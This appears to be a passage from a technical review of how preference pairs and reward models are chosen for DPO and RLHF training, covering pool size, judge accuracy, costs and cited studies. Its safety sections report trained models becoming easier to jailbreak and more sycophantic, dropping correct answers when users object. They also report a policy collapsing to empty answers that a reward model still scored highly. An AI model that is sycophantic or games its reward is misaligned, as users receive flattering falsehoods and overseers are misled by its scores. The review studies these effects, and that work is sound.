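Using a teacher as the writer gives up some or all of the on-policy data that a pool provides. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether this matters depends on the policy. They compared on-policy responses with static ones from other models in UltraFeedback, and labeled both with the reward model PairRM. The table gives the gain in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points, from one round of DPO.

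| Policy | Win rate before the round | Gain, static data | Gain, on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on static data | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

On-policy data was three times as effective as static data for Llama-3, but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round of training on static data, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses.

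Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A policy that rarely writes good answers first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer. Once it can write good answers, it benefits more from high-quality ones. To separate the effects of quality and variety from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy like the static data, but better and less varied. Training on these responses raised the untrained Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as training on its own responses. After a round on static data, the Llama responses raised it by 8.6 points, nearly three times the gain from more static data. Some of the apparent advantage of on-policy data therefore comes from its quality, though Zephyr's own responses still worked best in the second round.

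Sun and colleagues determine which kind of data a policy needs by using PairRM to compare its responses with the static ones and seeing which win more often. Llama-3's responses won 62% of the comparisons. Zephyr's won 40%, rising to 66% after Zephyr was trained on static data. Across five models with three starting points each, the responses that won more often were the better training data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but it then gained more from static data.

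Raising n may therefore be the wrong fix for a weak policy. A pool of 64 contains better responses than a pool of 5, but they still come from a model that rarely writes the kind of answer it needs to learn. Training it first on other models' responses may make its later pools more useful. All of these results depend on PairRM's labels, so a policy that PairRM underrates could look weaker than it is.

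### When a perfect judge is a poor teacher

A judge with perfect accuracy ranks every pair of responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a judge is optimal for best-of-n selection, because the response it scores highest also has the highest true reward in the pool. The sizes of the scores don't matter. A judge that scores four responses 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 selects the same response as one that scores them 0, 3, 7 and 10.

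Reinforcement learning uses the sizes as well. In policy-gradient training, the policy writes responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score above its average, in proportion to how far above they are. If all its responses get nearly the same score, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

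$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. A policy can therefore take arbitrarily long to learn anything from a perfectly accurate judge's scores, but it can learn quickly from a judge that gets almost every ranking wrong if that judge gives one excellent response a very high score.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the reward models on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without separating the responses any better.

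| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, even training directly on ArmoRM's scores was slower than training on one of the imperfect reward models. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward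 models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. Accuracy matters more later in training, because true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and can start to fall.

DPO ignores the sizes of the scores, so low variance does not slow it down in this way. Low variance can still leave a prompt without a pair when the judge rounds its scores or the developer filters pairs by margin, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. For example, a judge that would rank four good answers correctly may give all of them an 8 out of 10. Razin and colleagues' proof covers only the response that best-of-n selects, so it doesn't show that pairs from a perfect judge produce the best DPO policy.

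When a reward model chooses from an on-policy pool, its accuracy on the policy's own responses matters most, and standard tests can be misleading about it. In the table, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback is 13 points more accurate than the first one on UltraFeedback pairs, yet 7 points less accurate on the policy's responses. In the normal-error model, a judge with those 7 extra points can replace a good deal of sampling. A judge that orders 66% of random pairs correctly picks a response 0.56 standard deviations above average from a pool of 5, while a judge with 58.7% accuracy needs a pool of about 32 to do as well.

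The best judge also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models as policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied by policy. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

### Labels from very small models

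Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested how weak a judge can be. They trained models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels, then used them to label the other 70%. These judges agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

To reduce the effect of doubtful labels, they multiply each pair's DPO loss by a confidence weight:

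$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\text{margin}) - 0.5\big)$$

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, a margin of 1 gives 0.46, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91.

They compared this with DPO on the full set of human labels. The figures show how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the answer from the initial fine-tuned model.

| Data | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, weighted weak labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, weighted weak labels |
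|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| TL;DR summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weighted labels from the small judges did better in seven of the eight comparisons. This is possible because the human labels are noisy. A small model can learn their general pattern without reproducing every inconsistent choice, so 65% agreement with individual labels may understate how good its judgments are.

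The results need confirmation, though. Each comes from a single training run, and a reward model may give higher scores to policies trained on another model's consistent labels. The baselines may also differ, because Afzali and colleagues first fine-tuned each policy on the chosen responses, which depended on whose labels they used. If fine-tuning on weak labels produced a worse starting model, that model would have been easier to beat after DPO.

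Confidence weighting and a larger pool both give clear pairs more influence. West-of-N samples more responses until it finds two that the judge can tell apart, while Afzali and colleagues keep the existing pairs and reduce the weight of close ones. Their method averaged 72.3% across the OPT and Qwen policies, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs. Weighting would probably add little to best-vs-worst pairs from a large pool, because nearly all of them have wide margins and would get weights close to 1. It also can't correct the judge's confident mistakes. The West-of-N experiments showed smaller gains from weaker base models.

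### Tests of safety and honesty

Most of these results concern general ability or helpfulness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether a stronger writer also makes a policy safer. They trained each of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety-related prompts, using several ways of making the pairs. GPT-4o then rated how harmful each policy's answers to 100 harmful requests were. A simpler test counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The figures below are averages over the six models.

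| Chosen and rejected responses | Successful attacks, GPT-4o's ratings | Successful attacks, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response over the policy's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's response over the policy's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, by reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own, by reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 74% |

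GPT-4o rated a policy trained on its own responses as much safer than one trained to prefer a stronger model's responses. In a separate experiment with general prompts, the same methods produced nearly equal scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the difference in safety.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how easily a policy can distinguish the two writers' responses. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses nearly perfectly. The policy could therefore learn GPT-4o's style without learning when to refuse. In a similar dataset, matching the responses' average length and relevance to the prompt and removing formatting marks did not solve the problem, so the policy must have been using some other difference.

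However, the comparison changes both who writes the responses and how the preferred one is chosen. When GPT-4o's response was always chosen, nobody checked that it was safer than the policy's own, whereas a reward model chose from the policy's own pool. Using a reward model to judge a pool from 11 writers brought the attack rate down to 22%, so much of the difference may come from better labels. The mixed pool even did better than the policy's own on the refusal-phrase test. That test is cruder, since an answer can be harmless without using a stock phrase, but the advantage of purely on-policy data over a judged mixture is less certain than its advantage over unjudged pairs.

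Geng and colleagues also tested safety, with mixed results. Before DPO, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Training on the Tülu 3 dataset lowered this to 79.1, and training on the 3B-over-1.5B Qwen pairs, which did best on general ability, lowered it to 74.7. The 3B Qwen model, whose responses were the preferred ones, is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1), and Geng and colleagues think the policy learned from this difference. This can't be the full explanation, because the 3B Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B one, and training on their pairs still lowered the policy's score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which all these datasets shared.

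The clearest evidence that a teacher can pass on an unwanted trait comes from Blank and colleagues, who studied sycophancy in Olmo 3. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, objected to the answers with messages such as "That's wrong!", and measured how often a model abandoned its correct answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

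Most of the rise came from the delta-learning pairs. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels. They then trained policies on pairs from 15 combinations of writers and found that the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy.

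The pairs look harmless. Only 4% come from multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of which shows the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, so the trait seems to be spread thinly across the dataset. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase, which suggests the policy learned mainly from the contrast between the writers, as in the test with bold headings. Checking the labels would not have caught this, because the policy can pick up the trait even when the chosen response is the better answer in every pair.

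Taking both responses from one policy removes differences between writers. But a judge that favours agreeable answers could still select a chosen response that is more agreeable than the rejected one, and a larger n would widen that gap. In Olmo 3, the pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from many writers also raised sycophancy, though by less than half as much as the full dataset.

No published study appears to have varied n and tested the trained policy for resistance to jailbreaks, honesty under pressure, or adherence to a written constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a separate safety judge, but the team kept n at four. In the closest comparison, Jinnai and colleagues found that pools of 128 responses gave higher harmlessness scores than pools of 2, but those scores came from a reward model, not from attempts to make the policy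 misbehave. For truthfulness, the closest evidence is that TruthfulQA scores fell slightly in Xiao and colleagues' runs with larger pools.

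## More candidates per prompt or more pairs: spending a fixed budget

Sampling more responses per prompt leaves less money for additional prompts. A budget of 64,000 samples could produce 32,000 pairs from pools of two, or 1,000 pairs from pools of 64. The next table compares these options for best-vs-worst pairs, using the normal-error model in which half of the variance in scores comes from error.

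| n | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | True reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 12,800 | about 11,800 | about 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 4,000 | about 3,950 | about 50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1.66 |

Larger pools give better chosen responses and more accurate labels, but far fewer correct labels in total. The best pool size depends on how much a model learns from each pair and which part of the process uses the most of the budget.

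### What a pair costs

Sampling and scoring take more compute as n grows, but training does not, because each prompt usually yields one pair whatever the pool size. Counting passes through a network gives a rough comparison, assuming the policy and the reward model are the same size. Writing a response takes one pass over its tokens, and scoring it takes another. Training on a response takes about three, because it also involves computing how to change each weight, and DPO needs one more from the reference model. A pair contains two responses, so training on it once takes about eight passes.

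Sampling and scoring take ten passes per prompt when n = 5, slightly more than training, and 128 when n = 64. This count understates how long generation takes, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished response all at once.

Comparing responses in pairs can take many more judgments than scoring each one. *TaP* (2025) describes a dataset for which 65 language models each answered every prompt. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 2,080 judgments per prompt. The developers instead grouped the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each, which left ten possible comparisons. They always kept GPT-4's answer so that every pool had at least one good response.

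### Wider margins but less varied comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues studied how to choose n when training a reward model on best-of-n pairs. In the simplest version of their analysis, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same policy. With unlimited pairs, the reward that the model learns for a response is the logarithm of how much more often it appears as chosen than as rejected, plus a constant for the prompt. If u is again the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one, and the policy rarely repeats itself, the learned difference between responses A and B is

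$$r(A) - r(B) = (n-1)\,\log\frac{u_A}{u_B}$$

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, this margin is 0.59 at n = 2 and 8.8 at n = 16. A model trained on limited data estimates each margin with some error. An error of 1 could reverse a margin of 0.59 but not one of 8.8, so a larger n makes the correct order easier to learn.

The disadvantage of larger pools is that the pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. Both responses in a pool of two fall below the policy's median a quarter of the time, but all the responses in a pool of 16 do so only once in 65,536 pools. Pairs from the larger pools therefore give the reward model almost no direct comparisons between mediocre and bad responses.

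Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}$$

Here f and g are any two reward functions the model could learn, and Δf is the difference between f's rewards for the two responses in a pair. If λ is 0.01, there are two reward functions that disagree 100 times as much on the test pairs as on the training pairs. The training data then gives little reason to prefer one over the other, even though they may rank the test pairs differently.

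Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially as n grows. Their upper bound for best-vs-random pairs has a term that doesn't shrink, so connectivity may fall much less than the lower bound suggests. Even in a huge pool, a randomly chosen rejected response can be of any quality, so the data still compares every kind of response with the best ones. Best-vs-worst pairing loses more connectivity because nearly all its comparisons end up between the two extremes.

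They combine margin and connectivity in a lower limit on the reward model's accuracy after training on M pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; P\!\left(\left|\log\frac{u_A}{u_B}\right| \geq k + \frac{b}{n}\right) - \frac{D \cdot C(M)}{n^2 k^2 \lambda}$$

The bound holds for any positive k, so the best choice is the k that maximizes the right side. The probability is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least nk. The fraction limits how often estimation error is large enough to reverse a margin of that size. C(M) falls as the number of pairs grows, and b and D are constants. Doubling n would cut the fraction to a quarter if connectivity stayed the same, but would increase it if connectivity fell to less than a quarter of its value.

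Wider margins help a lot when there are few pairs, because estimation error is large. With many pairs, the error is already small, and Pukdee and colleagues recommend a smaller n so that the developer can put the savings toward more pairs. The formula alone doesn't show that small pools become more accurate when data is plentiful. The number of pairs, M, only scales the fraction, so the same n minimizes it for any M.

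### Testing the trade-off

One experiment used synthetic data with 16 possible responses, whose true rewards were defined by a small neural network. A larger n gave more accurate reward models when there were few pairs, but n = 2 did at least as well from 8,192 pairs onwards. At 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8.

This setting favours small pools. With only 16 possible responses, the best one is the chosen response in 40% of pairs at n = 8 and 12% at n = 2. The test also weighted every possible comparison equally, including those between two poor responses.

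Pukdee and colleagues then used UltraFeedback prompts and answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and treated a Skywork reward model's scores as the true rewards. They trained new reward models by adding a single layer to a frozen Llama model. Training on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy with small n rose to match accuracy with large n but never exceeded it.

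The next table compares the cost of these two options. The last two rows are calculations, and the last assumes the developer uses the pairs for one round of DPO.

| | 2,048 pairs, n = 16 | 8,192 pairs, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to sample | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Prompts needed | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Human comparisons to find the best responses | 30,720 | 8,192 |
| Passes for sampling, scoring and DPO | 81,920 | 98,304 |

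The smaller pools need half as many samples but four times as much training, so by this count they use more compute. The two options use the same amount if generating a response takes twice as much compute as scoring it, and the smaller pools use less if the ratio is higher. The smaller pools also need four times as many prompts, which may be hard to find in a specialised field.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger n when human labels are scarce, partly because they estimate that a tournament can find the best response in about log₂ n comparisons. But log₂ n is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses has four rounds and needs 15 human judgments, almost four times their estimate. The advice works better when people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they might with images.

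A developer can also change which responses enter the pool. In a test with 512 pairs and n = 4, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in certain score ranges more or less common. For safety data, adding lower-scored responses gave the clearest improvement, while adding high-scored ones substantially reduced accuracy. They explain that a reward model learns to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones more easily when many mediocre answers lie between them.

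None of this directly tests reward-model noise. The theory assumes error-free selection, and in the UltraFeedback experiment the same Skywork scores determined both the training labels and the correct test answers, so there were no label errors by design. With noisy scores, larger pools might do better than these results suggest if they also reduce label errors, as they do in the normal-error model. More pairs help average out random label errors, but not systematic bias. The experiments measure reward-model accuracy, and Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policies open.

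### Diminishing returns and published pool sizes

Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Xwin-LM*, tested how much a policy improves when its training responses are chosen from a larger pool. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 64 responses to each of 96,277 prompts, about 6.2 million in all, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scored responses, using half of the data. Raising n from 32 to 64 increased its win rate on the original AlpacaEval by 0.23 percentage points.

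Doubling n from 32 to 64 took about 1.5 million extra responses. The standard error at these win rates is about one point, so the gain could easily be due to chance. We would expect a small gain, since the average top score rises by only 0.27 standard deviations. Ni and colleagues consider 32 a good balance between quality and cost.

There was no sign of over-optimization in this range. When the reward model picked answers to the benchmark's questions, both its scores and GPT-4's judgments of the answers kept improving up to n = 64. However, GPT-4 had also labeled the reward model's training data, so the two may share biases.

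For DPO, Ni and colleagues kept the top response as the chosen one and varied the rank of the rejected one. The 7-billion-parameter policy did best when the rejected response ranked 32nd of 64, which was closest in score to the policy's own output, and did worse with responses ranked 8th, 16th, 48th or 64th. This fits the results from *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where the lowest-scored response in a large pool was also a poor choice for the rejected response.

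Published recipes mostly use much smaller pools. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the original UltraFeedback method as best-vs-random pairing from four responses. The developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also followed the UltraFeedback approach. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversations with real users, reports a pool of eight for online DPO, where the policy writes new responses during training.

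| Recipe | Responses per prompt | Reason for the number, where known |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4, from different models | – |
| Xwin-LM, 2024 | 64 | Gains levelled off beyond 32 |
| SimPO, 2024 | 5 | Enough for a significant gain, according to Xiao and colleagues |
| TaP, 2025 | 65, reduced to 5 | Fewer comparisons to judge |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, delta-learning pairs, 2025 | 2, from a large and a small model | The difference in size replaces the judge |
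| WildReward, 2026 | 8 | – |
| LLM-jp-4, 2026 | 4 | – |

The reasons mostly concern cost rather than noise. Lambert mentions pools of 10 to 30 or more responses, but these are for training on only the top-scored response, a method that can't use the contrast with a rejected one.

### Giving some prompts larger pools

All these recipes use the same n for every prompt, which can waste samples. Suppose a single sample is good 95% of the time for one prompt and only 5% of the time for another. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one good answer is 1.72. A developer could instead draw 10 samples for each prompt and spend the remaining 30 on whichever prompt still has no good answer. This raises the expected number to 1.87.

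*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. It uses 75% of the budget to sample every prompt equally and estimate each prompt's distribution of scores. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time to whichever prompt has the largest expected increase in its top score. With five prompts and an average of 120 samples each, the method typically beat an equal split in 54% to 62% of trials, depending on the models. It remained competitive with equal splits that used 20% more samples.

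Raman and colleagues tested this for answering prompts, not for building training pairs, and they measured success by the reward model's own scores. In the normal-error model, the expected gain from extra samples is proportional to the spread of the scores. A prompt whose scores vary widely because the reward model is unreliable would therefore get more candidates, giving an overrated response more chances to be chosen.

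The number of responses can also be set during sampling. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with three responses and keeps sampling until the expected improvement in the top score is too small to justify another. When used to answer AlpacaEval 2 questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it sampled 7.8 responses on average and had a win rate of 33.5%, compared with 36.0% for a fixed 32 responses.

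Wan and colleagues also used the method to build DPO pairs for mathematics over seven rounds of training. Accuracy was comparable to that with a fixed pool of 16 samples, and the average number of samples fell as the policy's answers became more consistent. They call this experiment preliminary and warn that a badly calibrated reward model could make the method stop at the wrong time.

### Hard prompts

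In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, difficult prompts did not benefit most from extra samples. Xiao and colleagues defined a prompt's difficulty by the average score of ten sampled responses, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched theirs in more than 85% of the cases they checked.

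They then raised n from 5 to 20 for the hardest prompts, using the best of the 20 as the chosen response. In two versions of this test, the length-controlled win rate of a Tülu 3 model was 33.6% and 33.2%, compared with 34.4% when every pool had five responses. Chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't help either, with win rates of 34.4% and 26.1%. Dropping most of the prompts worked better:

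| Prompts used for DPO | Tülu 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 27.9% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 31.4% |

Xiao and colleagues compared several cut-offs on AlpacaEval 2 before settling on 30%, which may exaggerate the gain. On Arena-Hard, the improvement over the full dataset was between one and two points. Ranking prompts with ten samples each also takes twice as many responses as building pairs from pools of five, so the method reduces training but not necessarily generation.

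The effect may depend on the policy. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hardest quarter of prompts worked almost as well as an equal number of easier ones (34.3% against 34.8%). Removing hard prompts could also be risky for safety training, because if a reward model gives refusals low scores, harmful requests will look difficult and the filter will discard them.

### Choosing which pairs to label

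When labels are expensive, a developer can sample a large pool of responses but label only the most useful pair. Melikidze and colleagues sample responses from 30 language models and use a reward model to predict each response's quality, with an estimate of uncertainty. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and a separate judge then decides which response is better. This requires annotating two responses per prompt, whereas finding the best and worst directly requires annotating all 30. Melikidze and colleagues report that their methods match or outperform earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

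Separating selection from labeling also helps with noise. If a response gets into a pair because the reward model scored it too high, the judge can still mark it as rejected. In ordinary best-vs-worst pairing, the same score selects the response and labels it. The developer still has to generate all 30 responses.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from such selection in online DPO. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest margins according to DPO's log-ratios. Its win rates were not consistently better than those of random pairs. With GPT-5 mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with the active method. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random pairs.

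Active selection did help in some unstable runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with two of the reward models, random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 10 and 12 points, while active selection barely changed it. They say this stability never led to meaningful gains in win rate, but in these two cases active selection also had higher average win rates (76% against 55%, and 97% against 79%). Results varied widely between runs, though.

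A reward model's errors can badly mislead training. In one Gemma-2B run with a safety reward model called Beaver, the policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still scored the trained policy above the original more than 70% of the time.

The different pools may explain why selection helped Melikidze and colleagues more. Responses from 30 models vary greatly in quality, so a random pair often misses the large differences that a careful search can find. Responses from a single policy are more alike, so searching gains less. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so other methods or larger models might give different results.
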